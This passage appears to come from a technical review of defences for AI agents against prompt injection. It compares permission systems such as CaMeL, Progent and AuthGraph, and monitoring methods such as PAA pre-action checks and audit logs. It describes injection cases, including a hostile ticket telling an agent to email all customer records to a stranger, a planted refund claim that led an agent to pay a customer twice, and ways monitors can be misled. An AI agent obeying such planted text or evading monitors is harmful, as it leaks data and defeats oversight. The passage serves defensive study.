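The labels also have to combine when data does. Agenra, one of the systems tested below, gives each value a sensitivity level $s$, a set of categories $C$ such as "credentials", and a mark $t$ for whether its origin is trusted. When the agent combines two values, the software works out a new label from theirs:

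$$s_{\text{new}} = \max(s_1, s_2), \qquad C_{\text{new}} = C_1 \cup C_2, \qquad t_{\text{new}} = t_1 \wedge t_2.$$

An email that draws on a confidential record and an untrusted ticket is therefore both confidential and untrusted. This choice is cautious, but it would make nearly everything the support agent writes untrusted, because nearly all of it responds to a ticket. A rule against sending untrusted text would then stop the agent from working.

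### CaMeL fixes the plan before reading anything

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It combines data labels with a plan that untrusted text can't change. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the system's parts. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts values from it. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, calls the tools and tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their tags against a policy.

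For a complaint about an invoice, the support agent's plan might be:

1. Open the ticket.
2. Have the quarantined model find the invoice number in it.
3. Fetch that invoice and correct it.
4. Email it to the address on record for the customer who filed the ticket.

Suppose the ticket also contains an instruction to email every customer record to a stranger. Only the quarantined model reads this instruction, and it can only return a value for the invoice number. It can't add a step, because the planning model finished the program before anyone opened the ticket.

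The attacker could still put another customer's invoice number in the ticket. The plan would then fetch that invoice and email it to the attacker, without any extra step. The policy can block the email if the invoice's tag lists only its owner as a permitted reader.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a mathematical model of agents that includes a version of CaMeL. It proves that, in this version, changes to data labeled untrusted cannot affect any value that tests as trusted. The proof covers every possible ticket, but only within the mathematical model. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the evidence for CaMeL's own safeguards is benchmark performance, not formal verification.

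The guarantee also depends on the policy's author to decide which arguments must be trusted. In the example from *The LLMbda Calculus*, the policy requires a trusted subject line and body, but the recipient's address comes from an untrusted email. Whoever wrote that email could have the message sent to the wrong person without breaking the policy, even though the labels are correct.

According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), which presents a competing system, CaMeL's labels disappear once a value enters a model's conversation, for instance in a summary. Labels also record only where a statement came from, so they can't show whether it is true.

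According to *Operationalizing CaMeL*, CaMeL by default rejects any tool call whose arguments depend, even indirectly, on untrusted data. Under this rule, the support agent could not use an invoice number from a ticket to fetch the invoice. The paper proposes sorting actions by risk, so that reading low-risk data needs only a basic check of its origin, while sending email or money needs the full check and extra approval. This seems sensible for the support agent, since most of its steps are lookups.

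### Rules that a model writes for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rules for each task that limit which tools the agent can call and with what arguments. The model revises these rules as the agent works. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on the messaging service Slack, so the model proposes to allow reading emails and posting messages. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model narrows the rule so that messages can be sent only to that name.

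One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and it might persuade the rule-writing model to allow that. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, therefore checks every revision. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that the rules $P$ allow, the system applies new rules $P'$ automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Any revision that would allow a new call needs approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen beforehand. Hostile text therefore can't widen the agent's permissions without that approval.

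With an agent running on GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as much useful work as before. On another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, the approver accepted every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user, so the low rates are evidence that the model wrote good rules, not that the approval step works. The initial rules alone, without revisions, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%.

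Shi, He and colleagues also tried three attacks aimed at Progent. In one, the planted text included an instruction for the rule-writing model to allow all tools. The attacks raised the success rate only slightly.

The researchers removed two AgentDojo attacks that try to steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, arguing that even a person couldn't detect such manipulation. Progent also doesn't check what an agent writes in its answers, so it wouldn't catch a ticket that gets the support agent to promise the customer an invented refund.

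Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, check which tool each argument came from. Their system, AuthGraph, compares two graphs. A planner that sees only the user's request and the list of tools produces the first, which sets out the expected tool calls and the acceptable sources for each sensitive argument. Another model produces the second, which records what the agent did and what information it used.

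In an example from the AuthGraph paper, a user wants a flight and a hotel, and a hotel listing contains a fake flight code. The agent passes the code to the proper booking tool, so a rule that checks only which tool is used would allow the call. AuthGraph blocks it because a flight code has to come from the flight search, and this one appears only in the hotel results.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 1%. Without its check on where values came from, the rate was 18%. That check isn't fully mechanical, because if the software can't find a value in the approved source, it may use a language model to judge whether the value could have come from there.

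Wang and colleagues argue that attackers can't influence the planner because it never sees untrusted text, but this is true only for the initial plan. When later steps depend on what the agent finds, the planner reads untrusted text too, and the only limit on what it can add to the plan is a list of tools fixed in advance.

### Rules that people write in advance

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rules fixed and uses a model only to describe each tool call. The model answers five multiple-choice questions, such as whether the tool serves the user's goal and whether the arguments fit the request. Nine rules, applied in order, then allow or deny the call. For the hostile ticket, the model should answer that the stranger's address doesn't fit the request, and the rules would block the email.

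The questions have 2, 3, 2, 4 and 2 possible answers, which makes 96 combinations, and the rules allow only 8 of them. A reviewer could check the whole table by hand, but that would not test whether the model picks the right row.

Ma and colleagues tested the system on 7,545 attacks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. With the model Qwen3-235B, the attack success rate fell from 26.5% to 0%, and the share of tasks completed during attacks fell from 62% to 50%. They also gave the describing model 95 malicious calls, each with a planted text containing the rules and a request for answers that would satisfy them, and the system blocked all 95.

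Two of the five questions concern only the user's request, and the researchers write that retrieved content can't affect the answers. But in the version they tested, one model answered all five questions at once from text that included tool results. In the test with malicious calls, answers to these two questions changed in the attacker's favour in 2.1% and 1.1% of cases. Some of this may be random variation. When Ma and colleagues repeated 50 queries 20 times each, MetaPermit gave the same verdict every time for only 42% of them. A model that judged each call directly did so for 32%.

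In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) keep the model out of permission decisions. Developers write the rules before the task starts, and a program with machine-checked proofs about its behaviour enforces them. In their main example, an agent has to send the public part of a private report to Alice, once. The text must come from the tool that removes private fields, and identical text from another tool doesn't qualify. The address must match the one returned by a particular directory lookup, and the agent may make only one attempt.

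The trials of Agenra with real agents were small. Planted instructions led a Qwen model to send the private report in 15 of 20 runs without protection and in none of 20 with Agenra, but a simple hand-written guard did equally well. The attacks also disrupted the agent's work. It ran with Agenra, with the simple guard and with neither, and in each case finished only 5 of 20 tasks. In a separate trial on GitHub tasks, newer Claude models resisted every attack without protection, so that trial could not show any benefit from Agenra.

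### Protection, useful work and cost

The first three rows of this table come from Wang and colleagues' comparison on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The last two come from the developers' own tests.

| System | Who writes the rules | Attack success rate, without and with the system | Useful work, without and with | Cost | Attacks adapted to the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Developers write the policies, and a model writes each plan | 40%, 0% | 79%, 53% | 9.2 times the running time | None in this comparison |
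| Progent | A model, for each task | 40%, 2% | 79%, 76% | 1.6 times the running time | None in this comparison, three kinds in its developers' tests |
| AuthGraph | A model, for each task | 40%, 1% | 79%, 76% | 1.9 times the running time | None in this comparison |
| MetaPermit | Developers | 26.5%, 0% | 62%, 50%, during attacks | One more model query per tool call | Planted text that revealed the rules |
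| Agenra | Developers | 15 of 20 runs, 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 tasks, 5 of 20, during attacks | About 1 to 3 milliseconds for a task of 3 to 5 tool calls, apart from the model's time | One trial, too small to judge |

Agenra takes little compute to run because it doesn't use a model to make decisions, but someone has to write its rules. Shivakumar and colleagues did not study how hard developers find this.

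CaMeL's results depend heavily on the model used. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 77% of AgentDojo tasks completed using 2.8 times the tokens, while Wang and colleagues measured 53% using 7.2 times the tokens. Developers may also run a competitor's system less skilfully than their own. These problems make it hard to rank the five systems from the figures, which are still good evidence that all five can stop known attacks.

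### How much unnecessary access remains

An attack success rate can also be low because the model ignored the attack, which leaves the permission system untested. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that AgentDojo's standard attack failed against their unprotected agent, so they tested the permission systems directly.

For each of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, they generated tool calls that the task needed and many that it did not, and asked each system whether it would allow them. Their main measure, leakage, gives more weight to more harmful calls:

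$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{total weight of unneeded calls that the system allows}}{\text{total weight of all unneeded calls}}.$$

A harmless read has a weight of 1, and an irreversible action that affects money or other people has a weight of 27.

The researchers wrote the "perfect" rules in the table from the benchmark's answers. The other systems used Claude Sonnet 5 to write rules or plans, or to judge calls. Permission Assistant is a model that judges each call against the user's request. AC4A has a model write a policy once per task. Auto mode, part of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, blocks calls that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's declared environment.

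| System | Leakage | Needed calls allowed | Tasks completed, without and with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect list of tools for each task | 35.5% | 100% | not reported |
| Perfect rules on arguments | 0.2% | 91% | not reported |
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96% | 86%, 74% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70% | 87%, 65% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90% | 88%, 88% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 72% | 86%, 51% |
| Auto mode | 30.1% | not measured | 92%, 89% |

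The first row shows roughly what an organisation would get if a flawless reviewer repeated the access review before every task, approving whole tools. Over a third of the weighted excess would remain. The narrower rules in CaMeL and Progent did better, leaving about a tenth, but perfect rules on arguments leave only 0.2%.

Sharma and colleagues give an example in which two systems fail in opposite ways. A user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, which should rise from 1,100 to 1,200. Progent allowed the correct payment, but also payments of 0 and 0.01. CaMeL refused all three, presumably because the new amount depends on a file that an outsider could have written. Permission Assistant allowed only the correct payment.

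That last result complicates the case for reviewing rules instead of models. Permission Assistant has no set of rules to review, yet it had the lowest leakage in the table and allowed the most needed calls of the systems tested. Its lead in leakage over CaMeL, Progent and AC4A is too small to be reliable, but the systems with explicit rules or plans were not clearly better at separating needed calls from unneeded ones.

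The measure is limited because AgentDojo's own checks confirmed only 27% of the labels that marked calls as needed or unneeded, and the researchers' rules determined the rest. One reason to trust the comparison is that Sharma also co-designed AC4A, which lost more useful work than any other system in the comparison.

### What a reviewer could sign

A reviewer of the support agent could certify that the rules allow email only to the customer who filed the ticket, that every tool call passes through the enforcement point, and that the labels correctly distinguish ticket data from customer database data. None of this requires predicting what the model will do. A new hostile ticket would not change any of these facts, so the approval would remain valid, and the reviewer could truthfully state that the agent will not email anyone else, whatever it reads.

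Agenra comes closest to making this possible, since its rules are a fixed text. The reviewer would still have to trust the declarations. If a tool performs an action that its developers did not declare, or the directory returns a wrong address, the enforcement program will apply the rules correctly and still allow a harmful call.

A reviewer could certify CaMeL's policies and interpreter. The plans would differ from task to task, but text from strangers can't influence them. A reviewer could also certify MetaPermit's table of 96 combinations, but would need tests to judge the model's answers.

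With Progent and AuthGraph, a model writes new rules for every task, so most of the agent's rules don't exist yet when the review takes place. Progent lets an organisation add general rules that the model can't override, such as a ban on emailing customer data outside the company. The reviewer could certify those rules and the setting for approvals. For everything else, the reviewer would have to rely on tests of how the rule-writing model behaves.

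Any report of these tests would have to name the model used. Sharma and colleagues ran four systems with Claude Sonnet 5 and again with the smaller Haiku 4.5, and the results of all four changed. Even with the same model and identical input, two runs of the same system agreed on only 91% to 98% of decisions.

Reviewers would also have to examine changes to the rules, which can have surprising effects. Shivakumar and colleagues describe an agent that should delete two files, A and B, once each. It has a single-use permission to delete B, followed by one to delete A. If somebody widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A before B uses up that permission and leaves none for B, because the system uses the first permission that fits. The agent can also delete A twice. A reviewer who only checked that both files were still covered would approve the change.

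Agenra includes a program that looks for such problems. Of 51 changes the researchers devised, it certified all 21 that kept every legitimate workflow intact and none of the 30 that broke one. But certification does not establish that a change is safe. For example, allowing the agent to send its report twice keeps every old workflow intact but also permits an unwanted second email.

### Wrong rules and careless approvals

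The rules may be wrong, especially if a model writes them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand.

Agenra's developers originally wrote rules that required the report text to be public, but mistakenly didn't require it to come from the tool that removes private fields. When they replayed calls recorded in their trials, these rules allowed five calls whose text came from another source. A new rule blocked all five, but it still allowed text from an attacker if the agent first passed it through the same tool. The developers needed another rule to prevent this.

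Explicit rules can at least be corrected. The developers could replay the five calls, find the missing condition and confirm that the new rule blocked those calls without stopping legitimate deliveries. A mistake in a model's judgement is harder to find and may recur in a different form. This is a good argument for fixed rules, but it applies less to rules when a model writes new ones for each task.

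*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* also warns that hostile text may lead Progent to loosen its rules. The solver is meant to prevent this, but it only detects when a change would loosen them. Somebody then has to refuse the change, and the studies of access reviews give little reason to expect people to do so reliably.

Only 6% of rule revisions in Progent's AgentDojo tests needed approval, so people might seldom have to decide. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion of them, no attack succeeded. But Progent's developers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and would reject an attacker's address. A support manager with a queue of requests may be less careful. A company could instead refuse all expansions automatically. This gave the best protection of the automatic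 settings, but the agent would be unable to finish some legitimate tasks.

### False data and open-ended tasks

Rules about origin can't help if the approved source is wrong. Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude this case. If an attacker alters the flight search itself, a false flight code still comes from the approved source, so AuthGraph accepts it. If the support agent may take refund amounts only from the refund policy, a false entry in that policy will still lead to wrong refunds.

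Such a rule does reduce the number of sources that people have to check. They can check the work of the two managers who can change the refund policy, but they cannot feasibly check every ticket. Origin rules are therefore most useful together with a review of who can write to each source.

The most serious practical objection is that, for many tasks, nobody can write the rules in advance. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on such open-ended tasks. The paper acknowledges that its attacks are weak against the latest models, but its main aim was to find out whether agents can still do useful work with a defence in place.

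In Wang and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4o, an agent completed 53% of AgentDyn's tasks without protection, 51% with AuthGraph, 7% with Progent, and none with CaMeL. Ma and colleagues also found that agents with CaMeL completed none. MetaPermit did better, but with Qwen3-235B, agents using it completed only 9% to 19% of tasks across the three groups, compared with 45% to 69% without protection.

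Ma and colleagues examined why CaMeL left tasks unfinished on both benchmarks. With the model MiniMax-M2.7, the attack and the task both failed in 5,581 runs, and in 4,706 of those the agent made at most two tool calls. The planning model typically wrote a program that fetched some information and then stopped. A better planning model might do more, but no planner can list steps that depend on a document it isn't allowed to read.

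AuthGraph kept more useful work partly because its planner can add steps after reading such a document, but this exposes the planner to whatever the document contains. Some requests make this exposure unavoidable. If a user tells an agent to do whatever an email asks, the user has made the email's writer a source of instructions, and Wang and colleagues exclude such requests from AuthGraph's protection.

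The support agent is better suited to rules written in advance because most of its tickets fall into a few types. Developers could write rules for invoices, refunds and address changes, and send everything else to a person. A general office assistant's tasks are more varied, so its owner would have to choose between broad rules that exclude little and narrow ones that leave much of the work undone.

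## Tests of continuous behavioural monitoring

The owner of a general office assistant can't write narrow rules for every task, so an obvious alternative is to monitor what the agent does. Vendors and researchers call several methods "continuous", although they observe different things and act at very different speeds.

| Method | What it observes | How soon it can act | What it could do about the hostile ticket |
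|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent access reviews | The list of permissions | At the next review | Nothing, because the list is the same |
| Withdrawing access after a risk signal | Reports that an account, device or session has become risky | Usually within minutes of the signal | Stop the agent, if something else has noticed the leak |
| Comparison with a baseline | The agent's actions and its usual pattern | Once its activity looks unusual | Raise an alert if the agent opens many records |
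| A check before each action | The proposed action and the steps that led to it | Before the action takes effect | Block the email, if the check recognises the problem |

More frequent reviews remove outdated permissions sooner. If a company reviewed access every day, a departed contractor's login would stay active for a day instead of a quarter. But someone who had to approve the same list every hour would probably soon stop reading it.

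### Withdrawing access when a risk signal arrives

When an employee signs in, an identity provider checks who she is and issues an access token, which other services accept until it expires. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group*, a session can last several days after the provider confirms her access at login. If the company dismisses her during that time, some services may keep accepting her token. Microsoft tried tokens that expire sooner, but found that they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk.

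Continuous access evaluation deals with this delay by having the identity provider and other services exchange messages when something changes. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved a standard for such messages in September 2025. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight types of event, including a revoked session, a changed password, a device that no longer complies with company policy, and a change in a user's risk level.

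The standard covers how to report a risk level (low, medium or high) but not how to work it out. It has no event for an agent that has read hostile text. Some other system would have to detect that the support agent was behaving oddly and report its account as high-risk.

Microsoft aims to respond to critical events almost immediately, but notice of an event can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. An agent that sent an email every ten seconds could send 90 in that time. Changes to access policies and group membership can take up to a day to take effect.

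Because services can now reject a token early, Microsoft lets some tokens last up to 28 hours instead of the usual one hour. The longer lifetime makes sense only if the applications support early rejection. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) includes the same caveat.

Programs get less protection than people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the feature responds to three events for a program's account: somebody disables it, somebody deletes it, or Microsoft's software detects a high risk. It covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, and excludes managed identities, which are accounts whose credentials Microsoft's cloud handles automatically. The feature would not cut off the support agent's access to customer records in another company's database.

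An enforcement point can stop an agent faster. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a system that checks before every action whether somebody has switched the agent off. The switch takes effect at the agent's next step, but somebody still has to know that the agent needs stopping. The check has to be quick because every action waits for it.

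### Authority that shrinks when evidence lapses

Shajari proposes reducing an agent's authority when the evidence that justified it no longer applies, even if nobody has seen the agent misbehave. A piece of evidence $e$, such as a test report, counts at time $t$ only if

$$\chi_e(t) = \text{Valid}(e,t) \wedge \text{Applicable}(e, X_t),$$

where $X_t$ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. A report on a trading agent may still be valid after a market crash but no longer be applicable, because the testers assumed a calm market.

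Evidence that meets both conditions supports claims such as "the agent can safely trade on its own." The company's policy translates these claims into limits on what the agent may do, which never exceed a ceiling set by the person responsible for the agent. Each change in authority gets a new version number, so if the agent's authority shrinks while an order is waiting in a queue, the enforcement point can reject the order because it carries the old number.

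Shajari tested the proposal only in a trading program with a simulated broker. In the main test, the agent could at first place live orders of up to $10,000. When the simulated market moved into an unfamiliar state, the software cut the limit to $1,000 and allowed the agent only to propose practice trades for a person to approve. It restored the original limits when the market returned to normal. Under a more risk-tolerant policy, with the same evidence, the agent could still place live orders of up to $5,000.

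Two other tests checked whether the software reacted to the right changes. A new colour theme on a dashboard left the agent's authority unchanged, as it should have. An order with an outdated version number failed before it reached the broker.

These results show that the software followed its rules once it had information about a change, but not that a company would notice the change in time or list every relevant condition. Recalculating an agent's authority took about 3.6 microseconds, but Shajari timed a different configuration from the trading one and excluded delays from models, networks and databases. The proposal also allows for evidence that hostile text is influencing an agent, but a separate detector would have to supply it, and Shajari did not test this part.

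For the support agent, the method would be most useful for detecting when test results are out of date. A reviewer could approve the agent's email permission on the condition that the injection test on file covers the current model, instructions and content sources. If a colleague loaded supplier catalogues into the retrieval store, the condition would fail, and a person would have to approve each email until somebody repeated the test. A new hostile ticket in the same queue would not violate the condition.

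### Comparing an agent with its usual behaviour

Unlike Shajari's method, which compares current conditions with those of past tests, a behavioural baseline compares an agent's current actions with its past ones. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a taxonomy of risks and controls for program accounts, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) say that one reason to look at an agent's behaviour over time is that authorised steps can be harmful in sequence.

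Suppose the support agent normally opens one customer record per ticket. A monitor that counts records will easily detect the change if the agent opens 200 after reading a hostile ticket. But if it opens only one extra record and sends one extra email, the count may look like an ordinary busy moment. False information is harder still to detect this way, because once an agent has quoted an invented refund rule for several weeks, the mistake is part of its usual behaviour.

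Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) object in *AI Identity*, a review of standards and research, that agents have "no stable behavioral anchor". The same input can produce different outputs, and a change to an agent's configuration can alter its behaviour after the company has registered the agent.

Random variation is a less serious problem than changes to the agent. The support agent may word every reply differently and still open about one record per ticket, so a company can choose measures that stay fairly steady. But a new model may open more records for good reasons, and the company can't easily tell such a change from an attack until it has collected enough data for a new baseline. A company that always uses the newest model may have to collect a new baseline every few months.

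A baseline is also much less useful if several programs share an account. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. The normal activity on a shared key combines that of several programs, so one agent's unusual actions are easier to miss.

### Checking each action before it takes effect

A check before each action can use the details of the proposed email and everything the agent has already read. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such checks work on recorded runs of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

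The researchers had a model design attacks for eight kinds of work, including handling orders, managing email and reviewing code. The agents then carried out the tasks with the planted text in place. The researchers kept 479 successful attacks and paired each with a clean run of the same task. From these runs they took 3,112 actions that would send, save or deliver something, and labelled 1,140 to be blocked because those actions advanced an attack.

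In one task, an agent had to issue two refunds and leave another order alone because the customer had already received a refund. A payment confirmation contained a planted statement that this refund had never arrived. The agent checked the order, amount and recipient against genuine records, then refunded the customer again, paying $3,612.59. It listed the payment in its report, and the rest of its work was fine.

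The researchers' own checker, Path-Aligned Attribution (PAA), splits a proposed action into parts, such as the amount, the recipient and the reason for paying. For each part, a model identifies where the value came from and what led the agent to use it, and quotes the relevant text. Ordinary code then checks whether the quotations are real.

PAA blocks an action when two conditions hold. First, text that an outsider could have written has changed the action in an important way that the user's task doesn't justify. Second, that text either lacks the authority to guide the decision or contradicts other evidence. In the refund case, PAA blocked the payment because the payment record still listed the order as refunded.

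The table compares PAA with ARGUS, an earlier checker that looks for trusted support for each action. Both ran on each of two models.

| Checker and model | Claude Code: hostile actions blocked | Claude Code: other actions blocked | Codex: hostile actions blocked | Codex: other actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAA, Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.1% | 6.0% | 86.0% | 7.7% |
| PAA, GPT-5.5 | 88.9% | 21.9% | 67.9% | 14.0% |
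| ARGUS, Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.1% | 32.5% | 47.3% | 15.8% |
| ARGUS, GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 43.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to ARGUS because it doesn't judge an agent's final messages, and the researchers counted all of those as allowed. On tool calls alone, with Claude Sonnet 5, ARGUS blocked 75% of hostile calls and 48% of other calls on Claude Code, and 78% of hostile calls and 20% of other calls on Codex. PAA blocked 87% of hostile calls on both agents and only 7% of other calls.

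A rule that relied on data labels alone and blocked every action influenced by text an outsider could have written would have stopped 84% to 100% of the legitimate actions, because the agents needed such text to do their work.

PAA's errors were also unevenly distributed. In code review, it blocked between 33% and 78% of hostile actions, depending on the agent and the model. It often missed final messages that relayed reports the attack had already corrupted. In clean runs with Claude Sonnet 5, it interrupted 5% to 7% of the tasks it could have stopped midway. It also withheld finished results in 8% of clean Claude Code runs and 14% of clean Codex runs.

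Each check typically took three or four model requests and 64,000 to 71,000 tokens. An organisation that checked 100,000 actions a day would use about 6 to 7 billion tokens a day on checks. It wouldn't have to check everything the agent does, since the recorded runs had about 25 tool calls each but only about three actions that needed a check. Liu and colleagues counted requests and tokens but didn't measure how long a customer would wait.

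The researchers replayed recorded runs, so they could not see whether an agent would have finished the task properly, given up or tried something else after a block. They also kept only attacks that had succeeded, so the number of attacks does not measure how often agents encounter or follow hostile text.

### Auditing long tasks

When an agent's context grows too long during a task, software often replaces the older parts with a summary, so the text that explains an action may disappear before the agent acts. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which such summaries kept an average of only 17% of the constraints that users had set. Halfway through a task, a support agent could therefore lose an instruction never to email outside addresses, even with no attacker and no change to its permissions.

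Shah and Kathrotia record each time information moves, for instance from a web page into the context, from the context into a summary, or from one agent to another. Each record includes the source, how much the system trusts it, and any approval in force. A digital fingerprint links each record to the previous one, which makes later tampering detectable.

The test used 240 multi-step runs, half of them clean and half with a deliberately introduced fault. The six kinds of fault, with 20 runs each, included hostile text with a fake source label, a summary that dropped a user's constraint, and the reuse of an old approval.

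| What the log contained | Faulty runs detected | Clean runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard records of the agent's steps | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Every movement of information, with fixed checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| The same, with checks by a model as well | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The poor result for tool-call logs matters for access reviews because a list of tool calls is often the best evidence of behaviour a reviewer can get.

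The 98.3% detection rate is less impressive than it looks, because Shah and Kathrotia designed both the records and the faults, and the faults closely match what the records contain. The test is good evidence that the records hold the information needed to find these six kinds of fault, but an unanticipated attack could be much harder to find. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but with only 120 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, at 95% confidence.

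Keeping the records adds little overhead. Each record typically took between 12 and 82 microseconds to create and took up about half a kilobyte. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a million runs a day, with a thousand records each, would produce about half a terabyte of records daily, plus the stored text they refer to. Checks by a model add more overhead because each needs at least one extra request.

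### Why most alerts would be false

In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, 37% of actions were hostile. Hostile actions are probably far rarer in ordinary use, where false alarms would therefore be a much bigger problem.

Suppose an organisation's agents take 100,000 actions a day and one of these is hostile. Its monitor detects 95% of hostile actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will raise about 1,000 false alerts a day, and at most one alert will be real. With $h$ for the share of actions that are hostile, $r$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false alarm rate, the probability that an alert is real is

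$$\frac{rh}{rh + f(1-h)} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.00001}{0.95 \times 0.00001 + 0.01 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.095\%,$$

or about 1 in 1,050.

If each alert takes five minutes to investigate, a day's alerts take 83 hours, or full-time work for ten people. After a few weeks of false alarms, the investigators may well start dismissing alerts as casually as busy managers approve entitlements.

A better detection rate would hardly help, because even if the monitor caught every hostile action, only about 1 alert in 1,000 would be real. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would help much more, because it would cut false alerts from about 1,000 a day to about ten.

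The measured false alarm rates are well above 1%. In the benchmark, 92% of PAA's blocks were correct on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5. If PAA kept the same error rates when only one action in 100,000 was hostile, it would block about 6,000 legitimate actions a day, and only about 1 in 7,000 of its blocks would be correct.

Permission rules and monitoring work better together than either does alone, because narrow permissions leave fewer actions for the monitor to check and so reduce false alerts. If permissions leave only 2,000 actions a day that could do serious harm, and the hostile action is among them, the monitor will raise about 20 false alerts a day. About 1 alert in 22 will then be real, and a small team could handle that many alerts.

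A second check on the flagged actions could also help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would reduce the 1,000 false alerts to ten. But two models that read the same misleading text may well make the same mistake.

Real attacks may also come in clusters. If one hostile ticket causes 50 leaks, a monitor that detects 95% of leaks will flag about 47 of them. A person who sees the alerts grouped by ticket is much more likely to notice their shared source than one who reads them one by one.

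The organisation could block flagged actions automatically so that nobody has to read the alerts. In the first example, about 1,000 legitimate actions a day would fail. This may be acceptable if the agent can ask a customer to confirm an address, but less so if it is paying salaries.

### Results from live use

None of the tests above took place in live use, which would show how often hostile actions occur and what staff do with the alerts. Oswal and Cadeddu have most of their system running in private pilots, but they say they report on its design and status, not measured outcomes.

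The consumer credit product described earlier did run in production, and its monitoring missed the most damaging failure, in which agents kept applying a policy after it had been superseded. A behavioural baseline would probably have missed it too, because the agents' behaviour had not changed.

### Misled monitors and late alerts

Hostile text may mislead a monitor as well as the agent if both read it. PAA's quotation checks prevent its model from inventing evidence, but the model still has to judge what the evidence means. Liu and colleagues did not test attacks aimed at the checker, and they acknowledge that such attacks could make it miss a hostile action or block a legitimate one. They also note that PAA can miss misleading text that looks like ordinary data if nothing else the agent has read contradicts it.

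Shah and Kathrotia use fixed checks wherever they can because these are harder to manipulate. Ordinary code can confirm that an approval is still valid or that a summary still contains a particular account number. For checks that need a model, they suggest extracting the user's constraints before the agent reads any outside text. A ticket that the agent reads later can't change this list, but it could still affect the model's judgement of whether the agent has kept to the constraints.

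Another objection is about timing. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that a decision made after an action has taken effect "is not a control but a report". This is a fair point about an email, which nobody can reliably recall. But a late alert can still limit the damage if the agent would otherwise send hundreds more, and the company can use it to identify which customers to warn.

Checks before each action largely avoid this delay. With Claude Sonnet 5, PAA blocked the first hostile action in 82% of attacked Claude Code runs and 84% of attacked Codex runs. In another 5% or 6% of runs, it stopped the attack only after missing at least one hostile action.

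The company also has to decide what happens when the checker fails. Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses every action it can't check, so a fault in the checker stops the agents from working. Liu and colleagues counted an action as allowed when a checker failed. The safer choice probably depends on the action. For example, a support agent could keep reading tickets during an outage but wait to send email.

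### Privacy and reviewing the monitor

Detailed logs help investigators, but they also create another copy of sensitive data. A full record of the support agent's work would contain customers' complaints, addresses and invoices, much the same information that the hostile ticket was meant to steal.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing identifiers in scrambled form and keeping full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store. This reduces exposure, but investigators still need some of the full text to understand what happened. Screenshots are harder to protect because a scrambled version would be useless to an investigator. If an agent has saved a note based on part of a conversation, Shah and Kathrotia also want to keep that part for as long as the note exists, which may be a long time. A company that has promised to delete old conversations would have to delete the note too or break its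 promise.

When an agent attempts an action that Oswal and Cadeddu's system doesn't recognise, the system records less than usual, keeping the names of the fields but not their contents. An investigator would learn that the agent tried to use a "recipient" field but not whose address it contained. This is reasonable for an action the system has already refused, but it would not be enough to investigate a leak.

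The monitor has its own permissions, which are often broad. To judge the support agent's emails, the monitor may need to read every ticket, every draft and every customer record the agent opens. An access review can check whether the monitor needs all of this access, and whether it has also acquired permissions to change records or send messages. The reviewer should ask who can switch the monitor off or raise its alert threshold.

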